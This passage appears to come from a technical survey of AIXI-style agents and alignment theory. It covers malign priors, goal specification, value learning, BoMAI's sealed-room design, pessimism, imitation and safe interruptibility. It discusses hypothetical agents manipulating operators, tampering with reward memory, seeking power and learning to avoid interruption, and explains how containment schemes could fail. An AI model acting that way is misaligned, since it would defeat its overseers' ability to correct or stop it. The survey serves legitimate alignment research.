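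A predictor with limited computing time would have to drop most such programs before any life evolved in them. Even the mild speed prior would penalize a program by about 332 bits for taking 10¹⁰⁰ steps. AIXI on a hypercomputer has no such protection. The arguments that its mixture contains superhuman predictors, such as a million copies of Terence Tao, and that it contains manipulators both depend on running time carrying no penalty. A predictor good enough to gain a large weight may also have its own reasons for making predictions.

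AIXI could be harder to correct than a pure predictor. A pure predictor sees the true bit after each prediction, so the beings' program loses its weight when it predicts wrongly. Solomonoff's error bound still limits the total damage to predictions, though the beings can save their errors for the moments that matter most. But if their program tells AIXI that some action would lead to ruin, AIXI may never try that action and so never discover the lie, as with the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter built that prior by choosing an unusual universal machine, whereas Christiano's argument is supposed to work for ordinary ones.

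### Replies to the argument

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. The beings' program specifies only the laws of their universe, a starting pattern and a place to read the output. The decision to deceive follows from what the beings want, so it adds nothing to the program's length. In the earlier example, "eight 1s, then 0s" was longer than "always 1" because the change had to be written into the program.

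The beings may also be unable to control the simplest outputs of their universe. A program that reads a cell from the first moment would print a long stretch of data before any life appeared. Christiano replies that programs that simulate our universe have the same problem, since the data they need to predict doesn't start at the Big Bang. Both kinds of program must specify a late starting time, and only the difference in their lengths matters. Some outputs might also change too fast for anyone to control, so the beings would use the simplest one they could control.

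Simulating other universes would take the beings a lot of computing power, which they might prefer to use for something else, even though the predictor has no such limit. Xu replies that some universes may have far more computing power than others, and that the beings could use one study of whom to influence for many targets. He concedes that the computing power required could be a problem if they needed a very exact simulation of our history. This seems to be one of the more serious difficulties, because a program keeps its weight only if it reproduces everything the predictor has already seen.

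Different civilisations might also want opposite things, so that their influence cancels out. But each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so the simplest universe might have most of the influence. Civilisations of equal weight could take turns. If there were 100 of them, each could try to influence a given decision with a probability of 1%.

Nostalgebraist raises a different objection, that to control a predictor, the beings have to understand what it will do while using less computing power than it does. In the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, someone answered that this kind of gap is common, because different algorithms for the same problem vary enormously in efficiency. The gap is as wide as it could be for AIXI, because no program can compute its actions exactly, so the beings could not predict them perfectly. But they may only need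 to predict a stream of data from our world, which AIXI takes to be computable, and guess when someone will make an important decision.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses whether any of this would be an error. Wyeth had thought that if the universal prior gives significant probability to our being in a simulation, then so should we, and that following the prior would not mean giving in to an attack. He has since partly changed his mind, because this view is convincing only if the universal prior is the right standard for what to believe. The prior's weights depend on the choice of machine, and Xu's beings deliberately concentrate on people whose machine makes the beings' universe simple. Someone with a different machine could give the same simulation a negligible probability without making a mistake.

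A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that the problem may have more to do with decisions than with predictions. We could accept that we might be in a simulation and still refuse to do what its owners want. AIXI can't adopt this policy, because it will obey the simulators if the programs with most of the weight predict that doing so will bring more reward.

The argument therefore shows how the universal prior could be malign, but not that it is. Whether it is malign depends on program lengths that nobody can calculate, and a difference of a few dozen bits could give the beings almost complete control over a prediction or almost none. The debate has taken place mainly in forum posts, ten of which appear in the index *Malign Prior Arguments*.

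## Giving a universal agent a goal other than reward

AIXI's equation scores outcomes only by reward, so AIXI has no reason to care about whatever the reward was meant to represent. Designers with a hypercomputer could keep AIXI's prediction and planning and replace the reward with what they actually care about, but they would have to write that goal as a function of something already in the equation.

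### Utility over histories and over programs

In the AIXI equation, each imagined future contributes its total reward multiplied by the weight of the programs that would produce it. The smallest change is to replace the total reward with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible history of actions and observations. *Save the princess*, a LessWrong post by Anja, takes this approach, so the agent evaluates its observations itself instead of being sent rewards.

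Mennen (2012) objected in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* that such a function still depends only on what the agent sees and does. Designers could give low utility to histories in which the agent seems to be fooling its own camera, but the agent would exploit any gap in their rules.

Mennen's alternative starts from the fact that a program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens in the program's world, including events the agent never sees. He therefore gave each program q its own utility, so that every imagined future contributes

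Σ(q) U(q, a₁ … aₘ) × 2^(−length of q),

where the sum runs over the programs that would produce that future's percepts. Suppose two programs produce the same picture of an apricot on a plate. In one the apricot is real, and in the other someone has put a photograph in front of the camera. A function of the history has to give both cases the same number, but U can give them 1 and 0.

Anja proved that the two methods can nevertheless produce the same behaviour. We can set the utility of a history to the average utility of the programs that fit it, weighted by their current weights. If the program with the real apricot has three times the weight of the other, the history gets a utility of 0.75. But someone must first assign a utility to every program. The average also requires dividing by the uncomputable mixture ξ, so a computer that could approximate every program's utility from below could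 no longer do the same for the history's utility.

In the discussion of the post, Mennen added that a goal should be able to refer to a program's internal state, such as a part of its tape that never affects the output. This is awkward because if two programs give the same percepts whatever the agent does, no experience can change the ratio of their weights. How much the agent cares about the hidden state of each will therefore always depend on which program is shorter.

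Anja also argued that an agent with a well-specified utility function would not build a delusion box, a device that replaces its own percepts. The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that the designers have identified every environment in which some action builds such a box, and have assigned a utility of 0 to that action's results there. The post takes its title from an example in which this assumption fails. The designers list the actions that would rescue a damsel in distress, and the agent saves a princess by playing Super Mario.

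One commenter on *Save the princess* pointed out that if the world is at least as complex as the agent's own computer, the mixture may contain no correct simulation of the world. The agent then evaluates its goal on approximations that gained their weight by predicting the camera's output well. These may still be badly wrong about what the designers care about.

### The diamond problem

In Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Yudkowsky asks for a program that would create as much diamond as possible if run on an unphysically large computer. He uses diamond as the goal instead of human values, which are too complicated for anyone to state precisely. A carbon atom, defined as a nucleus with six protons, counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. Utility is the total time carbon atoms spend bonded this way, measured for each atom by a clock that moves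 with it.

The full problem includes the anvil problem and the other difficulties an agent faces when it is part of its world. An easier version, also unsolved, puts the agent on a hypercomputer outside the world and assumes that nobody in the world predicts its choices.

*Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, explains why. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and we know how to interpret only their inputs and outputs, which correspond to the agent's actions and percepts. A program that perfectly predicts a webcam's output may contain a model of every atom in front of it, but we don't know where that model is or what format it's in. The program might list each atom with its bonds, or it might store the world in encrypted form and decode only the part that the webcam sees. Mennen's equation therefore includes the goal, as U(q, actions), but doesn't specify how to calculate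 it.

The article takes an extreme example from the debate about malign priors, a program that simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and predicts the agent's percepts. To count the diamonds in our world, U would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and find its concept of diamond. This would work only if the civilisation had such a concept and had already counted the diamonds.

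We could instead allow only hypotheses with labelled atoms. In the article's example, the designers know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated worlds made of indivisible atoms, in which the number 6 marks carbon and each atom has a list of the atoms bound to it. U can then easily count diamond by finding the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. The example also assumes that the agent knows how to translate simulated light into webcam data.

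The agent then sees the results of experiments in quantum physics, which no ordinary world of indivisible atoms would produce. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that the world contains an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent will try to maximise diamond outside this imaginary computer. The diamonds in our world consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, so the agent won't count them as diamond. It isn't clear what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

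Today's designers would use quantum fields instead of atoms, but the same thing could happen if physicists later found something more fundamental. The article therefore suggests a compromise, a hypothesis language that can express any computable sequence of percepts but also represents causes explicitly. U could then search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This might still fail, because the simplest hypothesis in the new language might simulate a program written in another language.

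The agent could also ask its programmers whenever it was unsure what its goal meant, but the goal would then have to define "programmer", and the agent might be as unable to find programmers among quantum fields as it was to find carbon.

### Translating a goal into a new model

AIXI-atomic's peculiar behaviour is an example of what de Blanc (2011) called an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Such a crisis occurs when an agent's goal is defined in one model of the world and the agent then adopts a better model in which the goal no longer has a clear meaning. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then learns quantum physics. AIXI never faces this crisis, because its percepts keep the same form whatever it comes to believe. De Blanc found that unsatisfactory, since a reward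 is only a proxy for the changes the designers want.

De Blanc had already offered a formula for carrying a goal over to a new model, though only for very small models, when *Ontology identification* stated that nobody had even a candidate. His models have a finite number of hidden states. An action moves the model from one state to another, and each state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes. To translate a goal, he looks for a map φ that gives, for every state of the new model, probabilities for the corresponding states of the old one, and a second map that goes the other way. He ignores the names of the states and chooses the two maps together so that each model simulates the other as accurately as possible, both in what actions do and in what the agent observes.

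He tested the method on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four positions, and whose utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle position with each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about ½. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other position has 0, as we would want.

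In a less clear case, where the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the method would give the new second position a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. This is one interpretation of the old goal, and the designers might not agree with it. In a similar case from *Ontology identification*, an agent that learned about neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. The article compares this to asking whether chimpanzees count as people once we know which parts of the brain they share with us.

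De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. A hypercomputer could help with the computation, but not with the restriction to a finite number of states, which is a problem because AIXI's programs can use unlimited memory. The method also needs an old model that resembles the new one, as the two corridors do.

### Why the utility must have a limit

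Diamond is also a difficult goal because there is no limit to how much of it a computable universe can contain. De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that an agent like AIXI can't work out the expected utility of anything if its utility function has no upper limit.

A number such as 10^(10^10) takes about ten characters to write, or 80 bits. Suppose that one program predicts an ordinary future, and another predicts the same future with that much extra utility at the end. If the second program is 1,000 bits longer, it has about 10³⁰¹ times less weight. But the extra utility, multiplied by that smaller weight, still adds a number with nearly ten billion digits to the expected utility, which far outweighs the ordinary future. Slightly longer programs can describe far larger numbers, without limit.

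The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a lower limit on that probability from the environment's description. AIXI's prior meets this condition, because a program of n bits guarantees its environment a weight of at least about 2⁻ⁿ.
- Utility depends on the infinite sequence of percepts.
- For any number, however large, a program can find a finite sequence of percepts that guarantees at least that much utility.

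To prove the theorem, de Blanc defined B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B(n) exceeds any given computable function of n for infinitely many n. For each n there is an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers at least B(n) in utility, whatever the agent does. The probability of this environment can't shrink faster than some computable function of n. Its probability multiplied by its utility is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many n, and a sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite total.

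The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If the utility function has no lower limit either, it is always undefined. The agent then has no basis for preferring one action to another, even with a hypercomputer.

De Blanc called the second assumption perhaps the most questionable, comparing it to supposing that people care only about their perceptions of their families. Dropping it doesn't obviously help, because a short program can simulate our world with a vast amount of diamond somewhere out of sight. Mennen's utility function over programs therefore has the same problem, and he simply assumed the function was bounded.

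AIXI's total reward is bounded, because each reward has a maximum and the agent has either a fixed lifetime or a discount. A diamond maximiser could use the utility function d/(d + c), where d is the amount of diamond and c is a constant amount that someone has to choose. This function never exceeds 1. If c is 10³⁰ tonnes, going from 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³⁰ tonnes raises utility from 1/2 to 2/3. Going from 10⁴⁰ to 2 × 10⁴⁰ tonnes raises it by only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so the agent would take almost no risk to double its diamonds.

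### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter work out in detail how AIXI could pursue a general utility function over histories. They want agents whose goals a user can specify, because they think AIXI would seek power whatever rewards people gave it.

They require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that any two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, the agent gets 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Mennen had found a similar example and the same remedy. For cases where the condition fails, he suggested choosing a policy that is within a tiny amount of the best possible and then following it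 forever.

Using general utilities also requires deciding how to treat the missing probability in ξ, which comes from programs that stop producing percepts. Suppose that after some action, ξ gives a probability of 0.5 to a future with utility 1 and 0.3 to a future with utility 0.2, the lowest that any endless future can have, leaving a probability of 0.2 missing.

If missing probability means death, the designer has to assign a utility to dying at this point. If that utility is 0, the action is worth 0.56, and if it is 0.9, the action is worth 0.74. If missing probability means ignorance, the agent can use the *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to one. This method assigns the missing 0.2 to the worst possible future, so the action is worth 0.6. Solomonoff's method of rescaling the probabilities would make it worth 0.7.

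The Choquet integral gives the same value as AIXI's usual recursive definition if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst that can follow is a reward of 0 forever. This no longer holds if 0 is not a possible reward. In the earlier example of a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2/3, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the Choquet integral treats an ending as a reward of 1 forever. This raises the value of the risky action to 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

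The choice also affects how hard the values are to compute. If the utility function is continuous, never negative and approximable from below, a computer can approximate the Choquet value of the best policy under ξ from below. If missing probability is treated as death and some rewards are negative, it generally can't. Approximating the value from below can help prove that agents like AIXItl approach the ideal as their limits rise.

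Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. They admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a better-justified way to rescale the probabilities. Their utility function lets a user state many more goals than AIXI does, but it still takes only actions and percepts as inputs, so it doesn't help anyone find the diamonds.

### Learning the goal from evidence

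Designers who can't write down what they want might let the agent learn it. In *Learning what to value*, Dewey (2011) proposed agents that are uncertain which of many possible utility functions is right. The designers define what counts as evidence by specifying the probability of each utility function given each possible history. The agent then maximises expected utility, taking into account its uncertainty about both what will happen and which function is right.

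Suppose a robot has to deliver a sandwich to one of two rooms and thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. Delivering to the right room scores 1, delivering to the wrong one scores 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. The robot expects 0.5 if it guesses and 0.9 if it asks first, so it asks. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post on LessWrong, explains that this works only because the robot judges its plan by the probabilities it will have after hearing the answer.

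According to the post, the agent can't gain anything by physically altering the part of its memory that holds the goal, because the designers' rule about evidence, not the contents of the memory, determines the probabilities. As long as that rule is right, this is a good answer to the concern that judging plans by future goals encourages the agent to switch to an easier goal.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies how an agent that is still learning its values can have a reason to manipulate what it learns, because it already has some values. Suppose a robot must find out whether someone wants tea or coffee, which are equally likely. Serving tea to someone who wants it is worth 1, serving coffee to someone who wants it is worth 0.5, and serving the wrong drink is worth nothing. Asking honestly has an expected value of 0.75. But if the designers' rule is that the person wants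 whatever they say, the robot can guarantee itself a value of 1 by talking them into saying "tea".

A better rule accounts for how the robot got the answer. An answer it would have got either way is no evidence, so the probabilities stay at ½ each and serving tea is worth only 0.5. The robot then prefers to ask honestly. Armstrong reports that the problem has a full solution for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, but he warns that requiring this kind of agent may be too restrictive.

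Dewey's proposal therefore assumes that the designers can write a correct rule about evidence and that the right utility function is among the candidates. Both are hard to guarantee. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* discusses open problems in learning values from examples that people have labelled. One difficulty, which also arises with rewards, is that the labels reach the agent as percepts, so "what people value" and "whatever leads people to give this label" can fit all the examples equally well. To tell these apart, the designers' rule would have to refer to people and what they value, but nothing in AIXI's programs is marked as either, just as nothing is marked as a carbon atom.

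### Defining the goal by a very long computation

With a hypercomputer, designers could also define the goal as the result of a computation that no real machine could finish. For example, they could define utility as whatever function a particular person would write down after a million years of careful thought in ideal conditions. They would need a precise description of the person, the conditions and how to read the result, but they wouldn't need to know the function itself when they switched the agent on.

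The agent could get that description in two ways. If the designers had an exact simulation of the person, they could write it into the goal, and the hypercomputer could run it for as long as necessary. They would not need to find the person inside an unknown program, but they would have to trust that someone who thought alone for a million years would stay sane and still want the same things.

If the designers have only recordings of the person, the agent has to infer the rest of the person using the universal prior. This is a version of the sealed-room case in the debate about malign priors, except that the beings in some simple universe could determine the agent's whole goal instead of influencing one decision. If a computer stopped the deliberation after a day because it was running out of time, the agent would get an unfinished answer, which might be nothing like the final one.

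### Whether unlimited computing power makes alignment easier

In one sense a hypercomputer must make the problem easier, because it can run any program that an ordinary computer can. A safe design for an ordinary computer would therefore work on a hypercomputer too. People disagree about whether solving the problem for a hypercomputer first is a good way to find such a design.

Those in favour of assuming unlimited computing power argue that it lets them study one difficulty at a time. For example, they can ask how an agent could work out people's values from their behaviour without asking how it could do so quickly. Arbital argues that if we can't say how to build an agent that makes lots of diamond, even with unlimited computing power, then complicated human values and slow computers aren't the only reasons alignment is difficult.

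Critics reply that practical AI systems consist of many specialised techniques and look nothing like AIXI, so a proof about AIXI may never apply to them. They also argue that AIXI showed the hard part of intelligence is efficiency, and that working systems usually come before the theory that explains them, as when Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer about a century before Turing's theory. Supporters answer that they can treat prediction as a component with a known purpose and later replace Solomonoff's method with any practical method that predicts well enough.

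Another criticism is that assuming a hypercomputer tends to produce paradoxes, or results that need an even stronger oracle than the one assumed. Supporters of the approach answer much of this criticism by accepting that an unlimited method should be the limit of methods that ordinary computers can run, so that more computing power brings them as close to it as we like. Solomonoff's predictor and a search for a proof, when one exists, both meet this requirement. Nearly optimal AIXI meets it if value is defined recursively, but a method that needs a second-level oracle does not.

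Some critics would start from limited computing power and take the limit only at the end. De Blanc's theorem shows why the order matters. With any finite list of environments, every action has a finite expected utility. But as the list grows, an agent with an unbounded utility function keeps finding environments that outweigh everything it has considered so far, so its preferences may never settle. Someone who looked only at the finite versions could easily miss this problem, which is a good argument for studying the limit as well.

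However, the restriction doesn't make the finite versions safe, because a program whose guesses converge to the right goal would act on wrong guesses in the meantime.

Diamonds may also be harder to find in AIXI's hypotheses than in a realistic agent's. According to *Ontology identification*, an agent with limited computing power would need a map of the world with several levels, so that it could think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. Its designers might be able to find "diamond" on one of those levels. AIXI doesn't need such a map, so the failure to define diamonds for AIXI is weaker evidence about real systems than it first appears. However, the article adds that nobody has a theory of how to reason with such maps, even with unlimited computing power. It also predicts that a real diamond maximiser would run into trouble as soon as it found a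 more efficient way to represent diamonds, long before it discovered new physics.

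## Changing the agent so that a wrong goal does less harm

Designers who can't write down the right goal could still try to limit what an agent does to pursue a wrong one. Several designs keep AIXI's way of learning but change how far ahead the agent looks, how cautiously it plans, or whether it pursues reward at all.

### Rewards that end when the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proposes an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives a fuller account. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps. If the operator opens the door earlier, BoMAI gets a reward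 of 0 for every remaining step.

BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. Suppose 40 steps remain and honest work brings 0.7 per step, or 28 in total. If BoMAI persuaded the operator to leave and take over the reward channel on its behalf, it would get nothing for those 40 steps, and rewards in later episodes would not affect its choice. AIXI would weigh the loss of 28 against the rewards it could get over the rest of its life.

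This argument is about BoMAI's incentives. BoMAI might be able to persuade the operator to do almost anything, but gaining power outside the room would not increase the only rewards it is designed to maximize.

The agent still has to learn that its rewards work this way. As Cohen and colleagues point out, the computer stores the rewards in its memory, where someone could change them later. As with the magic box and its camera, the agent can't tell from past rewards whether its reward is the number the operator gives or the number the memory ends up holding. An agent that believed its reward was the number in memory might trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that rewrites the memory. The sealed room alone doesn't prevent this, so BoMAI also needs a suitable prior.

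That prior penalises the memory BoMAI's models use during an episode, multiplying a model's starting weight by a fixed factor below 1 for each extra cell. Models can use unlimited memory between episodes without penalty. A model that simulates the outside world during an episode therefore needs more penalised cells than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens and only then computes what happened there. If the factor is 0.01 and the simulation takes ten more cells, the model's weight falls by a factor of 10²⁰.

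Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if its reward corresponds to something real that the agent's actions during an episode can't affect through the outside world. An agent that plans with a benign model is *unambitious*. BoMAI always plans with its single most probable model. They prove that as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that this model is benign in every episode from some point on approaches one.

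The theorem doesn't specify when that point comes or how severe the penalty must be. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal, though plausible, argument about the time before that point. They argue that the agent should soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if a person demonstrates this, and long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A more severe penalty can also lower the starting weight of the true model, which would make the agent slower to learn.

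The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than a true model of the world does. To test the general idea, Cohen and colleagues took ten simple control tasks and looked for the smallest neural network with an above-average score on each. A pendulum described by three numbers needed a network 8 units wide, while two versions of a walking robot described by 24 numbers needed widths of 400 and 1,600. Larger tasks generally needed larger networks, but the assumption compares models of the same room with and without the outside world, and they found no data on that comparison. The assumption also has to hold for programs like those in the malign prior debate, which could do much of their simulating between episodes, when memory use isn't counted.

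BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor, who chooses the actions for a whole episode. The probability of such an episode is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from it. Because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, the expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite, but the number of episodes with the mentor could still be infinite. If the probability in episode i were 1/i, the squares would add up to about 1.64, yet the mentor would take over about 14 times on average in the first million episodes and would keep taking over occasionally forever. In the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

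High reward doesn't guarantee good work, because the operator may reward a convincing answer that is wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, since an unambitious agent leaves them free to try again. They suggest, for example, putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question. They worry more that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets high reward. They answer that it can act outside only through the operator, who can leave and do nothing. This works against an open threat, but BoMAI is also indifferent to accidental harm. If the operator carries out a convincing but disastrous plan, the damage comes after the episode and doesn't lower BoMAI's reward.

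### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that considers many models and plans for the worst of them. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any selected model, then follows the policy for which that figure is highest. An agent with β = 0.95 is "95% pessimistic".

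Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the camera hypothesis from the discussion of reward channels, and 0.15 to the box hypothesis. Honest work brings a reward of 0.7 per step under both. Seizing the camera brings 1 under the camera hypothesis and 0 under the box hypothesis. An agent that maximises expected reward will seize the camera, because its expected reward for doing so is at least 0.8. A 90% pessimistic agent has to consider both hypotheses, so it values seizing the camera at 0 and keeps working. It won't even test the camera with a piece of paper if the test means giving up a step's reward, because under the box hypothesis it would never recover that reward.

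Cohen and Hutter present this kind of reasoning as informal motivation and don't claim that it settles the matter. Its conclusion depends on the numbers. With β = 0.75, the agent would consider only the camera hypothesis and seize the camera. If the test involved no loss of reward, pessimism would give the agent no reason to avoid it.

Their formal result is about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event and μ the true model of the world. The agent's class of models also contains a twin of μ that makes the same predictions until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent cannot tell the two apart before E, so the twin's weight remains a fixed fraction c of μ's weight. As long as the twin is among the selected models, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses a different action or, if every action's worst-case value is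 0, lets a mentor choose.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same kind of threat to make AIXI do nothing forever. Here the threat protects people, and the mentor keeps it from paralysing the agent, because the agent can rule out the twin if the mentor causes E and rewards continue.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

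where w is the starting weight of μ. If w is 2⁻²⁰ and c is 2⁻¹⁰, keeping this probability below 1% requires a β within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1. If the mentor first acts for long enough to raise μ's weight to ½, a β within about 5 × 10⁻⁶ of 1 is enough.

The designers don't have to describe the event or recognise it when it happens, but they do have to choose β. The right value depends on c, which they can't calculate for an event they haven't thought of. An event that takes more bits to describe generally has a smaller c, so any fixed β does not cover some complicated events. The proof also requires a class of models large enough to include the twin, and a mentor who can be trusted not to cause the catastrophe.

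The protection lowers the agent's reward because it applies to good events as well as bad ones. The first cure for a disease is as unprecedented as a new kind of disaster, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave both to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

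The agent can do better than its mentor in at least one simple case. If heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, a mentor who chooses by tossing a fair coin averages 0.75. The agent does better in the long run because it chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people at many tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. But the guarantee about new events can require far more pessimism than 99%, and it is much less clear that an agent that pessimistic would outperform anyone.

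### Copying a person and asking when unsure

An agent could also have no goal of its own and imitate someone instead. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and Hutter (2021) designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator what to do.

Suppose two policies are still plausible descriptions of the demonstrator. One goes left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.4, and the other goes left with probability 0.8 and right with 0.2. The imitator takes the lower probability for each action, so it goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.2, and asks with the remaining 0.2.

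Requests become rare because each answer is evidence about the demonstrator. Policies that keep predicting the answers badly lose weight, and once the remaining policies nearly agree, the lowest probabilities they give each action add up to almost one. Like Solomonoff's error bound, this result requires the true policy, here the demonstrator's, to have a positive starting weight.

Cohen and Hutter proved a limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator always acted. If the demonstrator's true policy is always among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. If the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with probability q, the demonstrator may also choose that action, so its total probability is at most (1 + q) times what it would be under the demonstrator alone. These factors multiply across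 steps, so if the values of q add up to at most 3 over the imitator's life, no event becomes more than e³, or about 20, times as likely. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator would then have a chance of at most about 20 in a million.

Taking the lowest probability also gives some protection against a malign prior. A policy designed by a manipulator can only make the imitator ask more often, not take an action that the true policy rejects. The drawback is that an imitator has no reason to do anything better than the person it copies.

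### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Designers can go beyond imitation by letting an agent maximise reward but penalising it for departing from an imitator's behaviour. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, which measures how much more surprising the agent's actions are under the imitator's probabilities than under the agent's own. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that this approach can fail when the imitator averages over all its models, as Solomonoff's predictor does.

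Suppose one model of the demonstrator is "behaves as usual until something unprecedented happens, then does whatever maximises reward". Like "eight 1s, then 0s" in the earlier prediction example, it fits all the data so far. If it is 20 bits longer than the correct model, it has about a millionth of the correct model's weight. Once something unprecedented happens, the agent can start maximising reward, and the imitator, which averages over its models, will give this whole course of action a probability of about one in a million or more, however long it lasts. The total penalty is therefore only about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per step over a million steps. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the real demonstrator, who would never act like this.

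*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends using the pessimistic imitator as the standard instead, a rule it roughly summarises as "Don't do anything I might never do". When the true policy is among the plausible ones, this imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so the penalty is at least as large as it would be if the demonstrator's own policy were the standard.

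But sometimes no policy is close to the pessimistic imitator. In the example with left and right, the imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8, so even the closest policy has a penalty of 0.32 bits. In an unfamiliar situation, they might add up to only 0.01, which raises the smallest possible penalty to 6.6 bits. The agent then has to ask a person for help, and it may keep needing help indefinitely.

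### Interrupting an agent without teaching it to resist

People may need to stop an agent whatever its goal. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how to keep a learning agent from learning to prevent or seek interruptions. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats this as part of *corrigibility*, the problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

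Suppose a robot can enter room A, where finishing its task earns a reward of 1, or room B, where it earns 0.6. Half the time, an operator interrupts the robot in room A and makes it leave with nothing. Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, estimates the value of entering room A from what the robot actually does next, including when it is interrupted. That value is 0.5, so the robot learns to choose room B and avoid the operator. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the best action available in room A, which is still 1, so the robot keeps choosing room A despite the interruptions.

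Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions, it learns a policy that would be asymptotically optimal if the interruptions stopped. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that people can interrupt independently. It explains that the probability that an agent obeys an interruption should grow towards 1 but can't be 1 from the start, because the agent must sometimes see what would have happened if it hadn't obeyed. Q-learning meets Orseau and Armstrong's definition if it explores enough, and they showed that a simple change makes Sarsa meet it too.

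They also proved that ideal, uncomputable agents can be made safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments. Unmodified AIXI doesn't qualify, because it isn't asymptotically optimal. An agent that does qualify has to keep exploring, so it runs the risk of self-destruction that Cohen, Catt and Hutter described.

Safe interruptibility also leaves the agent indifferent to the off switch. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to disable the switch or to protect it, so it might break the switch while doing something else.

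### When the agent is physical and only approximate

These proofs all assume that the agent affects the world only through its actions. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter explicitly require that nobody has tampered with BoMAI's computer. Part of their argument holds without that assumption, because the room still has a physical door and the agent would still gain nothing from what happens after the episode. But it could gain from tampering with its computer or manipulating the operator during the episode, and they accept that it may seek power inside the room.

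Pessimism could help with the anvil problem. A sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events, so it will not drop an anvil on its computer if neither it nor its mentor has done so before, even if it doesn't understand that it could die. This guarantee requires the true world to be among the agent's models, and a world that contains the agent's own computer may be too complex to be one of them.

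The imitator's task is easier because it only has to model the demonstrator, not the world. Its guarantee could hold even in an uncomputable world if the demonstrator's policy is in the imitator's class. But the guarantee compares the imitator with a demonstrator who takes the same kinds of action in the same world. If the imitator's computer overheats and starts a fire, that comparison no longer holds.

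The weak point of interruption is the switch. In the theory, an interruption replaces the agent's action from outside, but the agent's actions can reach the wires of a physical switch.

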